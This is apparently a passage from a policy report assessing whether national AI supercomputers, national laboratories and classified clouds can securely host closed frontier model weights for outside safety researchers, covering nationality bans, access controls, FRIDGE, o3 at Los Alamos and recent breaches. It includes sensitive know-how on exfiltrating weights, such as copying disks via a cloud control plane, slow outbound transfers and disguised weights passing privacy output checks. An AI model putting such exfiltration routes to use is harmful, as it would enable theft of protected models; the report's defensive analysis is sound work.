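Congress has concentrated on who may enter the national laboratories. *DOE Research Security Provisions on Table for Intelligence Policy Bill* (Ambrose, 2023) describes a Senate proposal that would have required counterintelligence screening for every visitor from a "sensitive country." A year later, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously to ban citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all the laboratories, except permanent residents and people with a waiver.

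The Energy Department objected that such a ban would significantly affect its laboratories. The White House opposed even a House version limited to the security laboratories, arguing that visitor screening already worked and that the ban would impede talks with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons. Congress still included a ban in the defense act for 2025, which covers the nonpublic areas of the weapons laboratories and allows waivers.

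The open-science laboratories remain accessible after review. In March 2025 Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton introduced the GATE Act to extend the restrictions to these laboratories. In January 2026 Cotton and ten other Republican senators urged the department to remove Chinese nationals altogether, citing the risk to its AI program, according to The Washington Times (2026). Lee's office said in June 2026 that Democrats were blocking the GATE Act in committee.

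Supporters of the ban also cite a congressional investigation that found about 4,350 papers, published from June 2023 to June 2025, that had Energy Department support and Chinese partners. The Washington Times (2025) reported that about half had links to China's defense research base. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party faulted the department for not creating a research security office until 2023. Because the papers were published openly, they are evidence of collaboration that may have helped the Chinese military, but they don't show that visitors stole anything.

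### Would a nationality limit protect the weights?

Lee and Cotton argue that China's intelligence law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, wherever they live. Those services can also threaten a person's relatives in China, and an American background check would not reveal such threats. The company Strider Technologies found that more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos later returned to China to do research. Most took their expertise with them openly, but their moves show that China's recruiters pay attention to the national laboratories.

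The usual exemption for permanent residents fits poorly with this reasoning. A Chinese citizen with a green card is still subject to Chinese law and may still have parents in China. A foreign intelligence service could also respond to a ban by recruiting people the ban doesn't cover. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, which favors freer immigration, counted 1,485 people who had committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 583 were born in America. Wen Ho Lee, Harold Martin and Hansen were all US citizens, so a ban based on citizenship would not have excluded them.

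The benefit of limiting foreign researchers depends on how much more likely an intelligence service is to recruit its own citizens than other people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a host has 50 researchers, eight of them Chinese nationals, and China's intelligence service has a 0.1 percent chance of recruiting each of the other 42. If its chance is ten times higher for each of the eight, at 1 percent, the host has an 11.5 percent risk of at least one recruit. Replacing the eight with researchers of other nationalities lowers that risk to 4.9 percent. If the chance is only twice as high, at 0.2 percent, replacing them lowers the risk from 5.6 to 4.9 percent. Prosecution records can't settle which ratio is closer to the truth, because they partly reflect whom investigators chose to watch.

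A computing center that excluded everyone on a temporary visa would rule out more than half of new computer science doctorates, including many people who could find flaws in the model or its protection. Rozenshtein warns that even a short-lived ban could lock out the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted it. Those excluded would also have no way to clear themselves, because the ban would be based on their citizenship rather than their conduct.

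A nationality limit is easier to defend for custodians than for visiting researchers, because there are few custodians and any two of them working together might defeat the host's controls. Researchers are more numerous, and the host has to review their code and cap their output whatever their nationality, because a foreign service could steal an American's account.

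## Security of national AI research computers

Several governments fund AI computers that outside scientists can use for free, and these would probably be the first considered for hosting closed weights. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives scientists time on machines with many different owners. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computer. The EuroHPC AI factories are European supercomputing centers with added services for AI companies. The Genesis Mission is a US program to connect the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories through a shared AI platform.

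| Program | Who may use it | How users prove their identity | Closed partition | Public position on foreign intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Researchers and educators based in the US | Varies by provider | NAIRR Secure, for sensitive data | A new operations center has to set security requirements |
| Isambard-AI | British universities, companies and public bodies | Sign-in through the home institution, then a 12-hour certificate | FRIDGE, for health data, not yet in full production | No work above a tier that offers no guarantee against them |
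| EuroHPC AI factories | Researchers and companies in the EU and associated countries | Varies by host | Varies by host | Possible limits on suppliers, but no common test |
| Genesis Mission | Laboratory staff and approved partners | Energy Department vetting | Varies by laboratory | Must meet federal security rules, with no attacker named |

The programs' public documents cover applications in much more detail than defenses. Centers have good reasons to keep some defenses private, so the lack of detail isn't evidence that defenses are missing. A developer would have to ask each center directly about its defenses.

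### NAIRR and its secure branch

NSF began NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Scientists apply through one portal for computing time that laboratories, universities and companies contribute. A developer willing to lend a model to NAIRR would therefore have to choose one of these providers and examine its security.

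Eligibility rules also differ between providers. Argonne National Laboratory refuses requests that give a personal e-mail address, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. An institutional address is some evidence of a real affiliation, but a hacker who has stolen a university account would have one as well. The NAIRR Pilot instructs applicants to leave proprietary information out of their proposals because staff at several sites read them.

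NAIRR Secure, which the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead, is the part of NAIRR closest to a secure enclave for model weights. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) describes it as serving research that needs privacy and security protections. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* mentions data enclaves and secure computers among the pilot's planned resources. Oak Ridge used NAIRR Secure to develop models that write cancer reports while complying with the US health privacy law, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*.

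NSF didn't mention NAIRR Secure in its September 2026 announcement of the permanent operations center, but the branch may be continuing under its two lead agencies.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, which also has to pay for the portal, training and outreach. Under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the center must set "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" while emphasizing openness. It may not use the award to buy or run the research computers. The center could therefore write a rule for hosting closed weights, but another organization would have to build the enclave.

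NAIRR also lacks a permanent basis in law. MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to provide one. Until NAIRR has that basis, a developer can't yet be sure who will be responsible for its weights in three years.

Some American universities already run protected systems that could serve as a starting point. Under agreements signed since January 25, 2025, researchers who download restricted human genetic data from NIH must keep it on systems that meet the federal standard NIST SP 800-171, according to UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*. The standard is meant to keep sensitive but unclassified information confidential, so it is more relevant to weights than rules meant mainly to keep a machine running. But NIST publishes a separate supplement, SP 800-172, for information that highly capable attackers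 are likely to target.

Congress has also ordered a pilot of secure computing enclaves at three institutions, under a heading about protecting American research from cyber theft. The text on GovInfo limits the pilot's purpose to securing federally supported research data and helping regional universities, so a private company's weights would not obviously qualify.

### Getting an account on Isambard-AI

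Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. A one-terabyte model could fit in the memory of fewer than 20 of them.

Applicants can come from universities, companies or the public sector. In the main open call, the *AIRR compute opportunity* run by UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, projects can request 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months. UKRI checks eligibility and expects applicants to do due diligence on their collaborators. Other applicants then score the proposals, and a partial lottery decides some of the awards. This is a reasonable way to share computing time, but the reviewers judge the science, so their approval shouldn't be treated as a security check.

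Once a project is approved, software creates its accounts and storage in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Alam (2026) counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users on the national access portal since July 2025. RAND would allow far fewer people access to the weights, so a host would have to approve entry to an enclave separately.

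Sign-in is more secure than at many older centers. After a researcher signs in through their home institution, a program called Clifton obtains an SSH certificate, which works like a temporary key. BriCS, the Bristol center that runs the machine, makes each certificate valid for 12 hours. An expired certificate found on another supercomputer would be useless to a thief, unlike the 430 credentials stolen from Fugaku. However, expiry doesn't end an open session, which the login node closes only after 24 hours without input.

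*DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) describes the Isambard team's plans for administrators before the full machine opened. Administrators would connect through an encrypted network with a second authentication factor and get administrative privileges for short periods. Logs would go to an off-site security center, which could trigger a "kill switch" for the network. The team mainly aimed to limit how far an incident could spread. These are sound measures against stolen accounts and insiders. The team sorted threats by type, such as unauthorized access and interrupted service, and didn't specify which class of attacker the defenses should stop.

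Users of the ordinary service share login nodes and can work in live notebooks, which the SL5 draft bans from a weight enclave. Bristol forbids them to interfere with each other's work or invade each other's privacy. Its terms don't describe the technical barriers between users, which may protect them considerably better than these rules do.

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* includes an Isambard-AI project by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Geodesic Research on whether science fiction can make AI misaligned with human interests. Isambard-AI is evidently useful for safety research, but this project doesn't show that any developer has trusted it with closed frontier weights.

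### Bristol's standard contract

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* and *Data Processing Terms* were written for ordinary research projects. A developer would surely negotiate its own contract, and the standard terms show how much would have to change.

| Standard term | What it would mean for closed weights |
|---|---|
| Users secure and monitor their own data and programs | The research team would have to notice a theft from its own project |
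| Users answer for everything done through their accounts, even without permission | The university would not accept responsibility for a stolen account |
| The university reports breaches of personal data without undue delay | Weights are not personal data, so this duty would not cover their theft |
| The university's liability is generally limited to £1,000 | The developer would bear almost the whole loss |
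| Users must share useful results with the public | Independent findings could be published, but the developer would need a rule for confidential details |

Under BriCS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, BriCS protects the buildings, hardware, network and system software, while users protect what they bring. Cloud companies divide responsibility in a similar way. This division works less well for weights, because an attacker who controls the underlying system can reach the weights however careful the users are.

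Neither the contract nor the shared-responsibility page mentions a security certificate. For comparison, EPCC, which runs the national ARCHER2 supercomputer in Edinburgh, is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the center identifies its risks and has procedures for handling them. Certification would be useful evidence of good management at any host, but the audit doesn't test whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

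### What "OFFICIAL" means

Bristol's terms come closest to addressing state attackers where they bar users from work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three tiers. Users may handle the more sensitive material within that tier, marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, only if they apply suitable controls themselves. The government's *Guidance 1.5* (2024) describes which attackers the protections at each tier should withstand.

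| Tier | Attackers it is designed for | Remaining risk | Minimum staff check for regular access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Roughly those a large private company faces | A foreign intelligence service using advanced methods may succeed | Ordinary pre-employment checks |
| SECRET | Capable states that may design an attack for one target | The most capable states can succeed if they are motivated | Security Check clearance |
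| TOP SECRET | The most capable attackers | Very little, though never none | Developed Vetting, the deepest clearance of the three |

At the OFFICIAL tier, the government aims for "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection" against foreign intelligence services. It relies on commercially available products that should make a break-in difficult and expensive. The government deliberately accepts some risk from states at this tier, which suits most government business.

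Company weights aren't government information, so they have no classification tier until someone assigns one. But a developer that wants assured protection against a leading state wants more than the British government promises even at SECRET. The standard terms also limit Isambard-AI's national security work. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited projects on AI for defense and national security, which would have to stay at OFFICIAL under those terms.

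### A closed partition for health data

British hospitals and universities keep sensitive patient records in secure data environments, also called trusted research environments. Approved researchers can analyze the records there but can't download them. Few of these environments have enough computing power to train large AI models. Supercomputers do, but Madge, of the Alan Turing Institute, describes them as shared systems with few controls on data going in and out.

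A project called FRIDGE extends an existing secure environment onto part of a supercomputer. O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, describes three steps:

1. Bristol or Cambridge, as host, cuts off a group of its computers from the internet and from the rest of the machine.
2. An outside institution, such as the Turing Institute or King's College London, takes control of those computers and sets them up under its own rules.
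3. The institution opens an encrypted tunnel between the new partition and its existing environment. The two parts can communicate only with each other.

In The Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility*, the host remains responsible for the hardware, the physical network and the isolation between tenants. The outside institution approves researchers, manages sign-in and encryption, and checks results.

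DARE UK (2026) reported that by July 2026 engineers had installed FRIDGE on Isambard-AI and on Dawn, the national AI computer at Cambridge, and were moving it toward production. A follow-on project with £487,300 from DARE UK will test FRIDGE on heart images, breast cancer samples and brain scans (DARE UK, *Research Exemplars*). The program has to grow from a few demonstrations to hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers.

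FRIDGE is the most promising of the public designs for hosting weights, because it gives part of a shared machine its own rules and its own managers. A developer could take the outside institution's role and control the partition, but then it would again decide which researchers get access. An independent body could control the partition instead, if the developer trusted it. Either way, a tunnel fast enough to carry medical images would need a hardware limit on outgoing data before it could safely connect to a frontier model.

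The main weakness, which O'Reilly acknowledges, is that the supercomputer's owner is still technically able to look inside the partition, although the hosting agreement forbids it. An intruder who took over the host's administrator accounts, or an administrator recruited by an attacker, might be able to do the same. O'Reilly concludes that the design may not be enough for highly sensitive data. A successor project, TRUSTEE, is studying confidential computing as a way to shut out the host, though a bribed technician might still defeat it.

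### Privacy checks and espionage

Secure data environments commonly organize their rules around the "Five Safes": safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. A committee approves each project, researchers receive training and accreditation, and the environment removes names and other identifying details from the data. Researchers work in a controlled setting, and staff check every result before it leaves.

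These rules would improve on those of an ordinary supercomputer. Researchers already accept that they can't take the data home, and their institutions have experience with output checks, which a weight enclave also needs. A draft agreement for connecting SAIL, a Welsh health databank, to other environments also gives each data owner a veto, and a developer could ask for the same right. SAIL's team had to review 120 policies and protocols to prepare for such connections, so copying the arrangement for weights would take more than a standard agreement.

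But DARE UK's *Paving the way for a coordinated national infrastructure for sensitive data research* (2022) explains the restrictions as a way to protect individuals' privacy and prevent misuse of data. The usual worry is a curious or careless researcher, or a published table that accidentally identifies a patient. Training and the threat of losing accreditation work well on researchers who want a career in the field, but they have little effect on someone who plans to leave the country with the data.

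The output check is meant to protect patients' privacy. For example, a checker should block a results table showing that three people in a small town have a rare disease, because a neighbor could work out who they are. But a file of disguised model weights could pass the same check, because it contains no information about any patient.

A single patient's record may take up only a few kilobytes, and releasing it is a serious failure, whereas a few kilobytes of model weights are worthless. Privacy staff therefore have to examine the content of small files closely, while a center hosting weights gets more protection from a strict limit on the total volume of data leaving its systems.

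Some health environments now allow researchers to take out AI models trained on patient data. The Eastern England environment tested software that estimates whether such a model reveals information about individual patients. Its team found the software slow and hard to set up, and complex statistical results still needed manual review. Exporting models would be a much bigger problem at a center hosting closed model weights, because a researcher who fine-tuned the model and took the result home would have taken the weights, however well the file protected patients' privacy.

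The Eastern England team also scored its environment at 98 percent on SATRE, the British specification for secure data environments, and met every mandatory requirement. This is good evidence that the environment is well run for its purpose. A developer would still need a separate test in which people try to steal a large file.

SAIL's team judged sending an analysis to the data less risky than copying the data into a temporary environment elsewhere. By the same reasoning, researchers should send their programs to the developer's servers rather than copy the weights, unless a study needs independence from the developer.

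### EuroHPC AI factories

EuroHPC is a joint body of the EU, other European countries and industry that buys supercomputers and places them at national centers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI factories in 16 countries. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time, and EuroHPC promises a decision within days on the fastest routes. Applicants must generally be based in the EU or a country that takes part in the relevant EU programs.

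The host center runs each machine under an agreement with EuroHPC, and the host country's law largely determines how the center may screen its staff. A developer choosing a machine in Finland or Germany would therefore also be choosing that country's screening rules. Sign-in also depends on the host. The Finnish center that runs LUMI, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, lets researchers sign in with accounts from their home institutions through the same European identity service that Isambard-AI uses.

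The EuroHPC regulation lets the governing board restrict which suppliers take part in a purchase, for security reasons or to protect Europe's strategic autonomy. These limits can reduce the risk that a hostile state tampers with the equipment. They don't affect what a visiting user's program can do, and the regulation doesn't specify which attackers a hosting center must be able to stop.

Two of the AI factories are at Jülich and Stuttgart, whose centers went offline during the attacks of May 2020. Those break-ins are a reason to ask what has changed, but they are not a measure of current security, because both centers have had six years to improve.

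### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services, scientific data and AI models. The following month, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

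National security is one of the mission's stated purposes, which sets it apart from NAIRR and Isambard-AI. The order requires the platform to follow federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The department must also vet outside users and make its partners comply with export controls. The order doesn't set a security test, such as defeating a particular class of state operation, and leaves the technical design to the department.

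The design of the shared platform will matter a great deal because the 17 laboratories range from open-science centers with thousands of foreign visitors to weapons laboratories with air-gapped machines. The platform is more useful when more laboratories can reach the same models, but each connection gives an intruder another possible route to them. For example, scientists at other laboratories can't use Los Alamos's copy of o3 through the platform unless Los Alamos removes the air gap.

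## Classified laboratories and government clouds as hosts

The only well-documented case of a developer placing closed frontier weights in a public research institution is the copy of o3 at Los Alamos. It runs on a classified network, so most scientists can't reach it. Defense and intelligence agencies also use closed models, mostly in classified clouds.

### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

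Venado, which Los Alamos inaugurated in 2024, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Isambard-AI in Bristol has more than twice as many. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) describes plans to use the machine at Los Alamos for public and classified research. In Venado's first year, scientists used it to study new materials, the treatment of disease and the reliability of power grids.

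On January 30, 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named o1 "or another o-series model" and said Microsoft would help install it. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a secure, classified network.

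OpenAI kept some role in how the laboratories would use the model. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security but did not say who would do the review. It also said that OpenAI researchers with clearances would advise on safety.

The weights arrived in May under armed guard, as Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* also reports after a visit to the laboratory. Carrying them by hand in locked briefcases avoided the risks of a long-distance link but did not protect against the people who loaded and unloaded the drives.

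On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified network. It said Venado had moved there "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less restricted network. Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system, so o3 may not have been exposed to the internet then. A developer in OpenAI's position would still want the contract to specify where the weights will be kept until the secure network is ready.

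The laboratories' scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. The National Nuclear Security Administration wrote in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that it was already using AI to analyze diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities. Planned work on Venado included the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats.

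The case shows that a government facility can hold a closed model's weights and use the model heavily, but it is weaker evidence that the weights are safe there. No theft has become public, but the government would probably keep it secret if weights were stolen from a classified network. The weights have also become less valuable to attackers since May 2025, as newer models have overtaken o3.

The case also does not show that outside safety researchers could use such a host. The known users all work for the three weapons laboratories. The announcements describe scientists using o3 as a tool and do not mention anyone studying its internal activity or fine-tuning it to find hidden capabilities. Los Alamos has done safety research with OpenAI, including laboratory studies of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, but that collaboration began before the weights arrived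 and did not depend on having them.

In 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing in a top-secret environment whether Anthropic's closed model Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025, Anthropic and the agency announced a filter that distinguished worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. A classified host has an advantage for nuclear evaluations because uncleared evaluators can't legally see the information they would need to judge the model's answers.

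### Classified cloud regions

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions. A classified region runs much of the same software as a commercial one, but on separate hardware. Amazon opened a top-secret region for US intelligence agencies in 2014 and a secret one in 2017, and Microsoft now runs regions at both levels. In December 2022 the Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared contract, worth up to $9 billion, for cloud services at every level from unclassified to top secret.

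The Defense Department sorts cloud services into four "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for information classified up to Secret. To run an IL6 service, a company must meet several conditions:

- The hardware serves only the government and is physically separate from the company's commercial cloud.
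- It is in a building the government has approved for classified material.
- Users connect through the department's secret network.
- Staff who can reach the systems are US citizens with at least a Secret clearance, and the company holds a clearance of its own.

The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews the cloud company's evidence and grants a provisional authorization. Each military office that wants to use the service must then approve the application it will run there. Top-secret regions follow the intelligence agencies' rules, which require the machines to be in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

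These conditions would keep out most of the attackers who broke into academic centers. But the government wrote them to protect secret documents from unauthorized readers, and they have no equivalent of a weight enclave's hardware cap on outbound data. An IL6 service may also serve offices around the world over the secret network, whereas the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would keep each enclave inside one building. A developer would have to add those protections itself or persuade the cloud company to add them.

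Closed models have been hosted in classified cloud regions since at least 2024. That May, Microsoft disclosed that it had put GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud for intelligence agencies, where about 10,000 people could in principle use it. In November 2024, Anthropic made Claude 3 and 3.5 available through an IL6 service run by the software company Palantir on Amazon's cloud. Newer models have presumably replaced these.

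### Who administers a classified cloud

The cloud company's cleared staff control the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers. The agency that rents the service controls its own accounts and files, and the model's developer usually controls none of these. In Amazon's commercial service for AI models, the weights are in accounts that Amazon manages and that customers and developers can't enter. If the classified version works the same way, government users have only black-box access, so a safety researcher with a top-secret clearance could send prompts but would need a new agreement to examine the model's internal activity.

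The clearance rule for administrators addresses a weakness that ProPublica, an investigative news organization, exposed in unclassified military clouds. In July 2025 it reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department systems at impact levels 4 and 5. The engineers were not allowed to access the systems directly, so Americans called "digital escorts" entered the commands for them, often without the skill to judge what the commands did. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days. Impact level 6 (IL6) requires clearances for people with access to its systems, but cleared staff still install updates that other people wrote, so they need to be able to read what they install.

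The main cloud companies also have a financial interest in the developers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. These investments give them a strong reason to protect the weights but make them awkward hosts for research that might embarrass the developer.

### Four hosts side by side

| | University center | Open-science laboratory | Weapons laboratory, classified side | Classified cloud |
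|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Login nodes on the internet | Most machines on the internet | No internet connection | Separate government networks that may join many sites |
| Cleared staff | Few or none | Some | All administrators and users | All administrators and users |
| AI chips | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | More than 37,000 in Oak Ridge's Frontier | 2,560 in Venado; about 44,000 in Livermore's El Capitan | Not public |
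| Access for researchers | Broad, including many foreigners | Broad, after review | Cleared people whose work requires it | Cleared people, usually through prompts only |
| Independence from the developer | High | High | Fairly high, though OpenAI has an advisory role on Venado | Lower, because the providers sell the models and invest in their makers |

Every machine in the table is large enough for serious research on a frontier model, so the main difference between them is who can use them. Even on Venado, a one-terabyte model would fill only about 0.4 percent of the chips' fast memory, though serving many users or fine-tuning the model would take more.

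Independence is harder to judge for a government host, because the government may have its own dispute with the developer. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised concerns about military uses of its AI while the administration restricted some of its models. Once the weights are behind an air gap, a developer can neither see what people ask the model nor switch it off. OpenAI accepted this at Los Alamos, presumably because it trusted the laboratory and supported the work. A developer at odds with the government would have to consider the risk of misuse by the host as well as theft by a foreign state.

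### What Mythos found in classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the four witnesses came from a trade association and three policy institutes, so nobody from the NSA or Anthropic was there to confirm or correct the claim.

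On June 23, a US official who would not be named offered a partial correction, telling Finley that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos and that it identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the agencies were probing their own defenses and that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion.

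The two accounts differ on how far the model got, which matters most to a host because finding a flaw falls far short of using it to steal data. Neither account is detailed enough to settle the question. Warner was repeating what he had heard from Rudd, and the official spoke anonymously for a government with good reason to play the matter down. The safest reading is that Mythos quickly found real flaws in highly sensitive systems, but that the number it could have exploited is unknown.

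Even that much weakens the case for relying on classification. If the systems had no connection to the internet, the agencies must have given Mythos access from inside or tested copies of the software. The test would then be good evidence of what an attacker could do after crossing an air gap, but weak evidence of how hard it is to cross one. An attacker who recruited an employee or tampered with a machine would also start inside, and could bring in an AI model. A model as good as Mythos at finding flaws would also make one compromised account in a classified network more dangerous than it was when RAND published its estimates in 2024.

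The agencies can use the results to repair their systems, though this also causes problems. In November 2026, NSANet, the NSA's internal classified network, went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as denying that a cyberattack caused that week's government and corporate outages. Clayton blamed a rush to update old systems with known vulnerabilities.

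### Thefts from isolated networks

The closest precedent for the theft of a weights file from a classified network is a 2016 theft at the CIA, in which a software engineer, Joshua Schulte, copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated development network. An internal CIA report from 2017 estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The lower figure is more than a tenth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the upper one is about the size of 21 copies of Kimi K3. The agency learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material.

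Everyone on the network had presumably passed a demanding investigation, and no outside hacker could reach it over the internet. The CIA's investigators blamed ordinary failings. Users shared administrator passwords, the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and staff could read old data indefinitely. The investigators also found that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the material had gone to a foreign intelligence service, which would have kept it secret, instead of to WikiLeaks. Schulte received a 40-year sentence in 2024, partly for unrelated crimes.

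In 2008, malware spread through classified and unclassified US military systems after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The Pentagon responded by temporarily banning flash drives. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later blamed a foreign intelligence agency for the attack.

Both cases are old, and the agencies have tightened their rules since. A research host would still have more trouble than the CIA controlling what people carry in and out, because its visitors bring their own code and want to leave with results.

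### The breach of the Air Force's cloud

On November 27, 2026, Reuters revealed that hackers had also got into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The Air Force uses it to coordinate operations, logistics, maintenance, weapons tracking and personnel records. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), said staff had discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so while upgrading the system. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken any data.

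Accounts of the breach's severity differ. ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the breach told the Associated Press it was a minor nuisance and affected no classified or mission-critical systems. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026) notes that one of Reuters' sources called it "a big deal" and that NBC News reported sensitive data may have been exposed. The Pentagon said its systems were safe but did not specifically deny the breach. The claim that no classified systems were affected therefore comes from one anonymous source, and the White House's security councils were still investigating.

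The hackers' reported method is more worrying for a host than the data they may have seen. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026) cites a source who says they used a software flaw to reach the platform's control plane, the software through which a cloud's operators create, change and delete servers. In many clouds, someone who controls it can copy a server's entire disk without signing in to that server. The copy may be encrypted, but the same control plane often manages access to the key.

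Classified clouds also have control planes. An intruder would first have to reach the classified network, but could then use the control plane to bypass the file permissions and sign-in rules on the server that holds the weights. A developer would therefore want to keep the encryption keys for its weights in separate hardware, controlled by people who don't run the cloud.

The Associated Press's source dated the intrusion to early 2026, and Reuters' sources put its discovery in roughly October or November. If both are right, the hackers also had at least six months before the intrusion was discovered. A file the size of Kimi K3 could be copied out in 180 days at only 100 kilobytes a second, a rate that a busy cloud platform might easily overlook.

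Cloud One is among several government systems breached recently. Hackers had also entered an unclassified CIA system and the FBI's national law enforcement database, according to ABC News. As in the SharePoint attacks of 2025, no loss of classified information has become public.

### The price of a clearance for research

Putting weights on a classified system would exclude most of the world's AI safety researchers. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. Green-card holders don't qualify, even though they count as US persons under export law, and neither would most of the scientists at American universities who hold temporary visas. Close allies such as Britain have agreements that let their own cleared officials see some American secrets, so a few government evaluators might get access, but a doctoral student in Toronto or Zurich almost certainly would not.

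Citizens who find a government sponsor still typically wait five or six months for a Top Secret clearance decision, based on 2025 processing times. A researcher who applied when o3 reached Los Alamos in May 2025 could have expected an answer in October or November. OpenAI released o3's successor, GPT-5, on August 7, three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was running. A permanent group of cleared researchers would avoid the wait, but the host would have to choose its members before anyone knew which questions about the next model would need answering.

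Researchers would also lose control over whether and when they can publish. Files on a classified computer generally have to be treated as classified until a trained reviewer decides otherwise, even if they contain only a graph of a model's errors. The laboratory may then review a paper separately before releasing it. Los Alamos's press release about o3, for example, is numbered LA-UR-25-28766, the type of number the laboratory gives to documents it has approved for public release. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for review for the rest of their lives.

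Much research on a commercial model would probably pass review, because the reviewers look for government secrets and a finding that a model flatters its users isn't one. They are more likely to hold back findings about dangerous capabilities. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, and results on hacking or biological weapons could be sensitive for other reasons. These are the findings other developers most need to fix the same problem in their own models. The filter for nuclear questions shows that a classified project can still produce something the public can use, though outsiders can't check the secret tests behind it.

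Even a published result would be hard to verify, because other scientists would need a clearance and an account on the same machine to repeat the experiment. The developer could rerun it on its own copy of the model, but the study would then depend on the developer again.

When Los Alamos moved Venado, a shared supercomputer, to a classified network, a number of scientific projects lost access to it, according to Vox. The laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science, instead of trying to accommodate uncleared scientists on the classified system.

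A laboratory could isolate closed weights without classifying them. A company's weights are not a government secret, so the laboratory could keep them on an unclassified network behind the same kind of walls, guards and air gap that protect classified systems. Foreign scientists could then work there under escort after a private background check, and reviewers would examine their results for hidden weights rather than government secrets. The laboratory would give up clearance investigations for researchers, but it could still require them for the dozen or so custodians who can copy the weights.

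## Which security level each kind of facility reaches

Nobody appears to have published an audit rating a supercomputing center, a national laboratory or a classified cloud on RAND's five-level scale. The facilities' public rules and past break-ins still allow rough estimates.

### Nine requirements at five kinds of host

The table compares each host's defenses with the measures that RAND and the draft SL5 standard call for at the upper security levels. "Met" means that public sources show the host taking roughly those measures, and "partly met" means that it takes weaker ones. "Unknown" means that public sources don't settle the matter, often because classified sites have good reason to keep their defenses private. A secure research partition is a closed part of a shared supercomputer, such as FRIDGE, the British design for health data.

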